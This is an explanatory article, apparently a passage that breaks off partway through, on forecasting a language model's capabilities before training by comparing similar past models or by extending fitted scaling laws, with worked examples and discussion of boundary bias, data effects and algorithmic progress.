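# Forecasting an AI model's capabilities before training: comparable past models versus fitted scaling trends

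## What can be known before a training run

Capability forecasting means estimating, before an AI model is trained, what it will be able to do. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or operate software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and the main phase of training at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers want to know what capabilities they will get for that money. Safety teams and regulators also want forecasts, because a new model may have abilities that call for stronger safeguards, which take time to prepare.

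A forecaster can predict a planned model's capabilities in two ways. One is to find similar past models and expect similar results. The other is to fit a smooth curve to the results of smaller or earlier models and extend it to the new one. Both methods start from the same few quantities.

### Compute, loss and task scores

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model predicts the next token in a passage. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens, and the whole computation is called a training run.

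Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For most language models a rule of thumb gives it from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, that research group's guide to its database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. Running one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, so two plus four makes six. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act, works through the case of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Some models use only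 part of their parameters for any one token, and for those N counts only the active part.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.9 means about 15%. Even a reduction that looks this small can cost a developer a great deal of money.

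Users and regulators care less about loss than about something closer to the task score, the share of a benchmark's questions or tasks that the model gets right. Task scores have two problems that loss mostly lacks. They have a floor, because a model that guesses between two options is right half the time, and they are noisy when the test is short. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows both problems in a set of small models. On WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, accuracy was still at chance (50.8%) at the largest compute budget. Another test, COPA, has only 100 questions, and the standard error of a single score was 4.8 percentage points, so a forecast that misses a COPA score by four points may still have been good.

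Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The developer then usually connects the model to tools (a web browser, memory, a computer it can operate) and to software that lets it plan and act over many steps.

### What the plan fixes and what it leaves open

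When planning a training run, a developer knows its compute budget because it has to reserve the chips. It also knows the architecture, the number of parameters, the training settings, and roughly which data it will use and in what mix. The European Commission expects companies to estimate training compute before the large run starts, and it accepts an error margin of 30%.

A developer can know the compute of a planned training run much more precisely than the public knows the compute of most past models. Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence. In the highest grade, the 90% interval extends a factor of three in either direction. In the lowest, which includes OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), the factor is about 31. A developer may therefore know the compute of its own planned model better than that of a rival's finished one, which makes the two harder to compare.

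The developer also has results from trial runs. Before the expensive run, it trains a model family, which is a series of small models with nearly the same data and recipe. For instance, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) trained models at Meta with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, covering 134 combinations of model size and data quantity. They write in *Skaling* that leading laboratories rely almost entirely on curves of loss against compute to project their largest runs.

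Before training, the developer has only a projection of the final loss. It also does not know how post-training will go, and may not yet have invented the methods it will use. This gap has grown because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that existing models trained with similar compute can differ a lot in reasoning or in following instructions.

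The third unknown is what tools the model will get. When a company argues to the European Commission that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, the Commission advises it to submit the architecture, the number of parameters, the data processing, the "expected tool use" and the "expected context length" (how much text the model can take in at once). The word "expected" is accurate, because a company can change its mind about tools long after the training run has ended.

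### Two ways to forecast

One way to forecast an AI model's capabilities before training is to average the results of the most similar past models. These past models are called comparables, and the forecast is called a nearest-neighbour forecast. An estate agent uses the same method when estimating a house's price from the average of three similar houses sold on the same street last year. Those prices already reflect what buyers care about in the street, including things the agent never thought to write down. But the method works poorly for a house twice as big as any nearby, and likewise for a model much larger than its comparables.

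Instead of comparing a new model with similar past models, a forecaster can fit a smooth formula to data from existing models and extend it to the new one. This is called a fitted trend, or usually a scaling law if the input is size, data or compute. It is like using hundreds of house sales to work out how much each extra square metre adds to the price, then applying the result to a particular house. The formula gives a prediction for a model of any size, including sizes nobody has trained, but the prediction may be wrong.

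People seldom use the name "nearest neighbour" for forecasts about language models, though it appears in older work on automated machine learning. *Dissecting Span Identification Tasks with Performance Prediction* (2020) describes auto-sklearn, a system that characterises datasets by their features and uses nearest neighbours to pick promising kinds of model, but does not predict a score. Other documents describe the practice in plainer terms. Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, commit to considering information about "similar models" when they look for risks. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company can skip some published summaries if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with another model.

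Company policies also compare new models with earlier ones. One test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for whether AI progress has sped up dramatically compares it with the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three model generations. Since its third version, the policy has also required a published discussion whenever a new model is "significantly more capable" than the models in the previous risk report.

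Statistical methods can also learn from past models. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded the size, number of training tokens, architecture and data mix of 92 open models, then trained decision trees to predict scores from these features. The trees sort models into groups by feature and estimate a new model's score from the past models in the same groups. This is similar to picking comparable past models by hand, except that an algorithm chooses which similarities matter.

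### A score, a ranking or a threshold

"How good will the model be?" can mean several things, and a forecast can be right about one and wrong about another. For example, a developer might forecast task scores of 50%, 60% and 70% for three candidate designs, then train all three and measure 62%, 71% and 83%. The forecast ranked the designs correctly, but its scores were 11 to 13 percentage points too low.

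These are poor forecasts of the score, since each is at least 11 points too low, but they rank the designs correctly, which is enough if the developer only wanted to know which one to build. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?* (2026), language models estimated how other AI systems scored on a benchmark, and the average error was subtracted before grading so that only the order and spacing of the systems counted. The language models put most pairs of systems in the right order. They did worse on systems released after their own training data ended, which are the ones a forecaster would most want to know about.

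Now suppose that 75% marks a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a safety policy or law requires stronger safeguards. The forecast for the best design was 70%, so the developer prepared no stronger safeguards, but the model scored 83%. The forecasts ranked the designs perfectly but wrongly put the best one below the threshold. Even a very accurate forecast can make this mistake, as when it predicts 74% and the model scores 76%.

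Real capability thresholds are harder to forecast because they are rarely defined as benchmark scores. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. A forecaster has to predict a model's scores and also judge which scores would amount to that ability. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls for a similar forecast of when a company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. That format seems right, because a single predicted score doesn't show how uncertain it is whether a model will cross the threshold.

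### Measuring the miss

The usual measure of accuracy for score forecasts is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between forecast and result, whether the forecast was too high or too low. For the three designs above, the distances are 12, 11 and 13 points, so the mean absolute error is 12 points. A method that always forecasts 12 points too low has the same mean absolute error as one that always forecasts 12 points too high, but the first is much worse for safety purposes.

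A forecast's error also means little without a baseline. In a pilot study in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), seven PhD students in the field read descriptions of tests and guessed the scores, making 140 guesses in all. Their mean absolute error was 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 they would have got by guessing the average score every time. Baselines also vary widely between benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues used the median score of past models as the prediction, it missed by 3.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, but by 15.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A forecast with an error of five points would therefore be much better than this baseline on GSM8K but worse than it on TruthfulQA.

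### Random tests and forward tests

The choice of models used to test a forecasting method matters even more. In a random test, which is the convenient option, the tester sets aside some past models at random, builds the forecast from the rest, and checks how well it predicts the missing scores. The remaining models usually include both larger and smaller ones than those set aside, and often some from the same family, so this tests interpolation, which is prediction inside the range of past data. A developer about to train its largest model ever needs extrapolation, which is prediction beyond that range. A forward test imitates this by building the forecast from weaker or smaller models and checking it on stronger or larger ones.

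A scaling law can be much less accurate outside the range of runs it was fitted to than inside it. Videau and colleagues fitted the most widely used scaling law to their small runs and got an average error of 0.81% on randomly chosen runs inside the range. On three runs well beyond the range, in both model size and data, the error was 5.17%. Their own modified formula had errors of 0.33% inside the range and 0.70% outside it. These errors are percentages of the loss, not points of task score. The choice of formula may matter little inside the range, where the errors differ by about half a percentage point, but outside it they differ by more than four points.

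Methods that predict from similar past models have a more basic problem with forward tests. The plain average of three past scores can never exceed the highest of them. Decision trees have a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on random splits of the 92 models and say it is built for interpolation. A similar problem arises when researchers estimate a model's full benchmark score from a small sample of the questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) built such estimators from weaker models and tested them on the strongest 30%. All but one did worse than averaging the results on a random sample of questions, because the patterns they had learned from weaker models no longer held.

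Predicting a model larger than those used in the fit is not always harder than predicting other sizes. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), a study of models that can look things up in a database, left out one model size at a time and predicted it from the others. The error was lowest, at 5.3%, for the largest model (3 billion parameters), and was 33.4% for the smallest (30 million). But 3 billion parameters is small, and the result covers one family of models trained with one recipe. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the same kind of test more cautiously, treating the error on its largest left-out size as the minimum to expect for any larger model.

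The strictest test of a forecast is to publish it before the models exist. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and checked them on 30 stronger ones. They also registered their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newly released models, and the predictions held up well. However, the formulas require a model's scores on other benchmarks, which don't exist before training.

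## Forecasting from comparable past models

A nearest-neighbour forecast requires a description of the planned model and a list of finished models with known scores, both of which a developer has before training starts. The arithmetic is easy, and the main difficulty is deciding which past models count as similar.

### The procedure

The forecaster first builds a catalogue with one row per finished model. Each row lists attributes that a developer could also state for a planned model, such as training compute, number of training tokens, data mix, architecture and date, along with the model's task score. All the scores should come from the same benchmark, run in the same way. This is hard to do over several years, because models soon reach the top of most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting one common scale to 1,324 scores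 from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. The predicted score is 50% when the two are equal, rising towards 100% as capability exceeds difficulty and falling towards 0% as difficulty exceeds capability. The catalogue can then include models that have no benchmark in common. However, a single number per model can't show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

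Take an invented catalogue of five models that differ only in compute, and a planned run at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Log₁₀ of compute | Task score | Distance from the planned run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²³ | 23.00 | 32% | 1.30 |
| 3 × 10²³ | 23.48 | 41% | 0.82 |
| 1 × 10²⁴ | 24.00 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 24.48 | 58% | 0.18 |
| 1 × 10²⁵ | 25.00 | 66% | 0.70 |

Compute is measured on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase is one unit. The smallest model used a twentieth of the planned compute, and the largest used five times the planned compute. The log scale sensibly treats the largest as closer to the planned run, whereas plain FLOP would treat the smallest as closer. The log scale also fits how scores behave, since Ho and colleagues found that their capability numbers rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

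With several attributes, the distance between the planned model and a past one is

d = √[ w₁(x₁ − a₁)² + w₂(x₂ − a₂)² + … ]

where each x is an attribute of the planned model, each a is the same attribute of the past model, and each w is a weight. A larger weight makes a difference in that attribute count for more. Attributes that aren't numbers, such as architecture, can enter as 0 for "same" and 1 for "different".

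Suppose compute has a weight of 1 and age in years a weight of 0.25. A past model that differs from the planned model by 0.3 units in compute and is two years older has a distance of √(0.09 + 0.25 × 4) ≈ 1.04. A second model that differs by 0.5 units in compute and is equally recent has a distance of 0.5, so it is the better comparable despite the worse match on compute. Forecasters can set the weights by judgement, or try several sets and keep the one that best predicts models they have temporarily removed from the catalogue.

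The forecaster then picks the k nearest models and averages their scores y, usually giving closer models more influence:

forecast = (y₁/d₁ + … + yₖ/dₖ) ÷ (1/d₁ + … + 1/dₖ)

For the planned run with k = 2, the weighted average is (50/0.301 + 58/0.176) ÷ (1/0.301 + 1/0.176), or about 55%. The plain average of the two scores is 54%.

The choice of k is a compromise. With k = 1, the forecast depends on one model, whose score may be off because the benchmark is short or the random seed was lucky. With k = 5, the neighbours are always the whole catalogue, so the plain average is 49.4% for any planned run. The weighted standard deviation of the neighbours' scores serves as the uncertainty. Here it is about four points, so the forecast is 55%, give or take four points. Two neighbours are very few for estimating a spread, and a real forecaster would want more.

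*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests a similar procedure. It sorts models into bins by pretraining compute and gives each bin one constant score, chosen so that 98% of the bin's models should fall below it, to estimate what good post-training can achieve. Among models from the following period, the share that fell below the score differed from 98% by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The average error was 2.2 points for a smooth S-shaped curve and 3.6 for a single constant that ignored compute, so binning achieved a bit more than half of the curve's improvement over ignoring compute. However, the test covered only new models within the compute range of the older ones, and averaging does worst outside that range.

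### The edge of the data

Suppose the developer plans a run at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times its largest so far. The two nearest models scored 66% and 58%. Their plain average gives a forecast of 62%, which is lower than the score of the developer's largest existing model. Weighting by distance raises the forecast to 63%, and using only the nearest model raises it to 66%, the highest forecast that any choice of k or weights can give.

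The five models show how regular this error is. If the forecaster predicts each of the three middle models by averaging the scores of the models on either side, the forecasts are 41%, 49.5% and 58%, and the real scores are 41%, 50% and 58%. If the forecaster instead predicts each of the three largest models by averaging the two just below it, the forecasts are 36.5%, 45.5% and 54%, and the real scores are 50%, 58% and 66%. Every one of these forecasts is 12 to 13.5 points too low. Statisticians call this boundary bias. It occurs because the neighbours of a planned model at the upper edge of the data are all weaker than it, whereas in the middle some are weaker and others stronger, so their differences roughly cancel.

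The two neighbours' scores are eight points apart for both the run at 10²⁶ FLOP and the run at 2 × 10²⁴, so a forecaster who relied on that spread would attach about the same uncertainty to both forecasts. But the larger run is much farther from its nearest neighbour, at a distance of 1.0 compared with 0.18 for the smaller run. This distance is more informative than the spread, and anyone who publishes such a forecast should include it.

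Boundary bias matters most for the largest runs, because a record run uses more compute than any past model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, or 0.7 units on the log scale. A developer that keeps up with this pace will find few or no comparable models that used more compute than its next big model. The largest runs are also the most likely to produce abilities that no earlier model had, and the bias causes forecasters to underestimate the new model.

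Forecasters usually correct for this by starting from the predecessor, the largest comparable model, and adding an adjustment for the extra compute. In the invented catalogue, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP added 16 points. If the next tenfold increase adds as much, the new model will score 66 + 16 = 82%, which is 20 points above the average of the two neighbours.

But the adjustment is a fitted trend, and its slope comes from only two models. The forecaster can't confirm from the comparables that the next tenfold increase will add as many points as the last, and the increase before that added 18. The slope also can't continue forever, since two more such steps after the 82% would take the score to 114%. The nearest-neighbour method still supplies the starting level, which is useful because the predecessor's score already reflects the developer's data, training habits and way of running the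 benchmark, so the forecaster doesn't have to model any of them.

### Data matters more than architecture

Real models differ in much more than compute. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) investigated which differences change how a model's loss relates to its abilities. They trained small models of two very different designs, Llama and Mamba. Llama is a transformer, the design behind most language models, in which each token can draw directly on every earlier one. Mamba is a state-space model, which instead carries forward a compressed summary of the text. The researchers trained both on several public text collections, added models others had published, and measured more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

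For each setup, the researchers plotted the loss on ordinary text against the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and the points formed a smooth curve. They then changed one ingredient at a time, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve. Model size, context length and optimiser settings made almost no difference, and architecture and tokenizer made little. Changing the training data shifted the curve a lot.

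Two of their Llama models had the same size, 417 million parameters, and the same average loss on ordinary text, 3.58, but were trained on different data. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on C4, a more general web collection. The average loss on the benchmark answers was 4.04 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 4.78 for the C4 model. Swapping Llama for Mamba on the same data, at nearly the same size, changed that loss by at most 0.18. The data also affected which abilities a model had. The FineWeb-Edu model did much better on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, with a loss of 2.24 against 5.33, while the C4 model did slightly better on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

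If this holds generally, two models with the same data and the same pretraining loss should have similar abilities, even when their designs differ. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of expressing loss) and assume it in their method for learning from small models.

Architecture still matters when a forecaster matches models by compute, because it affects the loss a model can reach with a given amount of compute. It becomes nearly irrelevant only when the forecaster matches by projected loss, which a developer can do but an outsider usually can't. The evidence is also limited, because the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had at most about 420 million parameters and no post-training, and a lower loss on correct answers doesn't always bring a proportionate rise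 in the share of questions answered correctly.

Catalogues rarely record how carefully a developer tuned training settings such as the learning rate, and this tuning matters a great deal for small models. Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A small comparison model may therefore have a low score because nobody tuned it properly, and a forecaster who attributes the whole gap between small and large models to size will expect too much from a larger model.

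### Why models of different dates mislead

Training data has changed over time, partly because developers know which benchmarks their models will be tested on. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, contrasts Qwen3, which was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, with the older Llama 2, which was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark includes such questions.

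Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how training on test-like material affects comparisons at equal compute. They split 56 models that had only been pretrained, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding such material to pretraining. At the same compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material for each kind of task, the gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks.

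They call the cause "training on the test task", which means practising the kind of task that the test contains. They regard this as acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike cheating, in which a model sees the actual test questions. One of their experiments separates practice from memorisation quite well. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. By this measure, newer models had no advantage. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered answer options, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorising the answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem mainly to have been better at multiple-choice tests.

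This is a serious problem for a nearest-neighbour forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts a new model's GSM8K score by averaging the scores of two comparables with the right amount of compute, one from each side of the November 2023 divide. If those scores are 19 points apart, the average will be nine or ten points too low for a model built the new way. Using only recent comparables would fix the forecast of the score, but the forecaster still wouldn't know how much of that score comes from practice, which matters if someone wants to infer a broader ability from it.

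A developer could also give every comparable model the same fine-tuning, then forecast the planned model's score after that fine-tuning. This works best where good training data exists. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that on reasoning tasks, the same model's scores can differ considerably depending on which training set the tester chooses. For specialised tests such as clinical decision-making, a tester would have to pay experts to write the data. The paper proposes reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training set.

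### Correcting for algorithmic progress

A forecaster who has to use old comparables can try to adjust for improvements in methods since they came out. Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and the factor by which the required compute falls is called the efficiency gain. Effective compute is the new model's training compute multiplied by this gain. If methods have become three times as efficient since a comparable came out, a new run at 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the older model's scale.

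To estimate the yearly gain, Ho and colleagues first measured how much capability rises with compute when nothing else changes, using three families of Llama models, each with a single recipe. On their scale, capability rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They then found that, at fixed compute, the capability of leading models had risen by about 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. However, the estimates varied widely across the three families, and the full range ran from no gain to a factor of 50 a year.

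If all five models in the invented catalogue are two years old and the gain is sixfold a year, a new run at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 6² × 2 × 10²⁴ = 7.2 × 10²⁵. This correction moves the run from the middle of the catalogue to well beyond its upper edge, where averaging no longer works. With no gain, the run would stay at 2 × 10²⁴, and with a fiftyfold gain a year, it would be at 5 × 10²⁷. These positions are 3.4 units apart on the log scale, while the whole catalogue covers only two.

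Other estimates don't narrow this down much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. It also criticises an earlier estimate for assuming that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If that assumption is false, the same correction can't suit comparable models from different developers.

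The right correction probably depends on the size of the model as well. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. A gain measured on large models would therefore be too big a correction for a small one. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but is a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. Their experiments were small, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions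 for large models rest on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the sources of progress with experiments that combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, which suggests that a forecaster can treat data and recipe as separate attributes. The combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year, perhaps because many improvements help only at larger scale. At that rate, the correction for a comparable model that is two years old is a factor of about 2.5, compared with 36 under Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

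Forecasters can keep the correction small by using recent comparable models whenever possible. For a six-month-old model, a sixfold yearly gain means correcting by a factor of only 2.4, and even the fiftyfold gain means a factor of only about seven. However, limiting the comparison to recent models leaves fewer to choose from.

### Missing compute and data

Many developers no longer publish the attributes that matter most. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, lists parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration as no longer available for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers out of 100, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that training data and training compute were among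 the areas where companies disclosed least. According to the survey's web summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Models that anyone can download are not always better documented. DeepSeek and Alibaba release such models but scored 32 and 26, both below the average.

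Outsiders can estimate compute, but the errors are large compared with the distances between models in a catalogue. Epoch AI's least certain estimates can be off by a factor of 31, or 1.5 units on the log scale. In the invented catalogue, that distance separates a model that scores 41% from one that scores 66%. Training data is harder to estimate from outside, and guessing from model size can be badly wrong. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits careful selection and cleaning of data.

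The public knows least about the past models most comparable to a record-size training run. The developer has full records of its own previous model, which is another reason to start the forecast from that model. A regulator or outside researcher who wants to check the forecast may have to work with much smaller models or ask the developer for its records.

### Choosing the reference class

Forecasting from similar cases is much older than language models. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied the simplest version, which puts a new case in the same category as the most similar past case. They proved that with unlimited past cases from the same distribution as the new one, its error rate is at most twice the lowest that any method could achieve. A record training run doesn't meet these conditions, because the number of past models is limited and the new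 model doesn't come from the same distribution.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1969) faced a shortage of comparable cases when he searched five years of Northern Hemisphere weather records for pairs of days with nearly the same weather, to see how fast the weather diverged afterwards. He found many mediocre matches but no really good ones, because too many numbers have to agree at once. Matching AI models on many attributes causes the same problem. Ten yes-or-no attributes allow 1,024 combinations, so 92 models, the number Liu and colleagues had, would leave more than 90% of the combinations empty. A forecaster therefore has to match on a few attributes and accept that the past models will differ from the new one in the others.

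Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that planners pay too much attention to the details of their own project and too little to how similar projects turned out. Kahneman once belonged to a textbook team that expected to finish in about two years, although one member knew that similar teams had taken at least seven, if they finished at all. The team took eight years. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed the idea into reference-class forecasting, in which the forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, collects their results, and places the new project within that distribution. His 2004 guidance for the British Department for Transport recommended adding 40% to a rail project's budget for a 50% chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance. A capability forecaster could use errors in past forecasts in the same way, with a larger margin where a surprise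 would do more harm.

The standard objection to reference-class forecasting is that the forecaster chooses the class. For the run planned at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the two nearest models give a forecast of 55%, while the average of all models with at least 10²⁴ FLOP is 58%. If only the three smallest models were the developer's own, their average would give a forecast of 41%. Each class is defensible, but if stronger safeguards were required at 56% or above, the choice of class would determine whether the developer prepared them. A rule that lets a company compare its new model with a "similar" one gives the company the same choice.

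Matching on training data and date, as the evidence above supports, rules out some convenient reference classes. Before the run, a developer can also write down which attributes it will match on, how much weight each gets, and how many past models (k) it will use. It can publish how well the same rule would have forecast each of its earlier models from only the models that came before. This makes it harder to choose a class because of the forecast it gives. With a handful of comparable models, though, several rules may forecast past models equally well and still give different forecasts for the next one.

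## Forecasting from a fitted trend

Unlike an average of comparable models, a fitted trend can produce a forecast higher than any score in the catalogue. But the forecaster has to assume that the formula still holds at sizes nobody has trained.

### Loss as a function of size and data

The most widely used scaling law predicts pretraining loss from two numbers that a developer chooses before training:

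L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The forecaster estimates the other five letters, which are constants, from existing runs.

E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It can't be zero, because many different words could follow "She opened the" and no model can always predict which one the writer chose. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) equates E with the entropy of natural text, or its inherent unpredictability. The term a/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and b/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

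Take invented constants of E = 1.7, a = 300, b = 900 and α = β = 1/3. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 27 billion training tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.7 + 300/1,000 + 900/3,000 = 1.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.3

Making the model and the dataset each eight times larger halves both of the shrinking terms, so the loss falls to 2.0. That takes 64 times as much compute. Another 64-fold increase in compute lowers the loss only to 1.85. If the developer enlarges the model but keeps the dataset at 27 billion tokens, the loss can never fall below 2.0.

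The formula is wrong at the extremes. As the amount of data approaches zero, the predicted loss grows without limit, although an untrained model has a finite loss. The formula also implies that a larger model is always better for a given dataset, but a model far too large for its data can overfit and get worse at predicting new text. Neither fault matters much for an ordinary pretraining run with plenty of data.

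Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably with scale over many orders of magnitude, and concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised the formula above and concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Both teams fitted smooth curves to fairly small runs, but their advice about large runs conflicted. Lourie and colleagues recount that early language models were under-trained because of the first team's conclusion. A later study traced the disagreement to methodological details, such as how to count parameters and whether to tune small models separately at each size.

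### Estimating the constants from small runs

The developer first trains models from one family with various combinations of N and D, and records the final loss of each run. A computer then searches for the five constants that bring the formula's predictions closest to those losses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the simplest version, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and recorded losses.

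Most forecasters use a variant that Hoffmann's team introduced. It compares the logarithms of predicted and measured loss, so a 1% miss counts equally at any level of loss. It squares very small misses but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, which stops a single failed run from pulling the whole curve towards it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) explain in *Ambiguous Fits* that a computer adjusts the constants step by step until no small change improves the fit, but a better fit may exist elsewhere. The original procedure therefore starts from a grid of 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result. It may still miss the best fit. With a similar grid of 3,125 starting points, the fitting error on four real sets of runs was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible.

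Once the constants are known, the forecaster calculates the predicted loss from the planned N and D. A careful forecaster first runs a forward test on the largest of the small runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends looking for a pattern in the misses. Random misses are probably noise, but if the predictions are too high at both ends and too low in the middle, the formula probably has the wrong shape.

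Forecasting from a fitted trend can work very well. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page for one model in the openly developed Delphi family, describes a forecast that the project registered in advance for the final loss of its largest Delphi run. That run used 10²³ FLOP, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and needed 300 times less compute than the run.

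### How small the runs can be

Many researchers believe models below about 100 million parameters are too small for reliable scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues tested this by fitting the loss formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and predicting the loss of a model with 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest one fitted. They trained all the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

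At each of the four smallest sizes, the researchers tried more than 800 random configurations of seven training settings, including the learning rate and batch size, and fitted the law to the best results. They then repeated the fit as if they had tried fewer. With 4 configurations per size, no law appeared. With 16 it was too noisy to estimate, with 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. The fit from the full search had a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character at 268 million parameters (bits per character is a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens).

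Other choices mattered less for whether a law appeared. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable results. Gradually lowering the learning rate at the end of training made the law more precise, cutting the squared test error by 98%, but the researchers could recognise the law without it.

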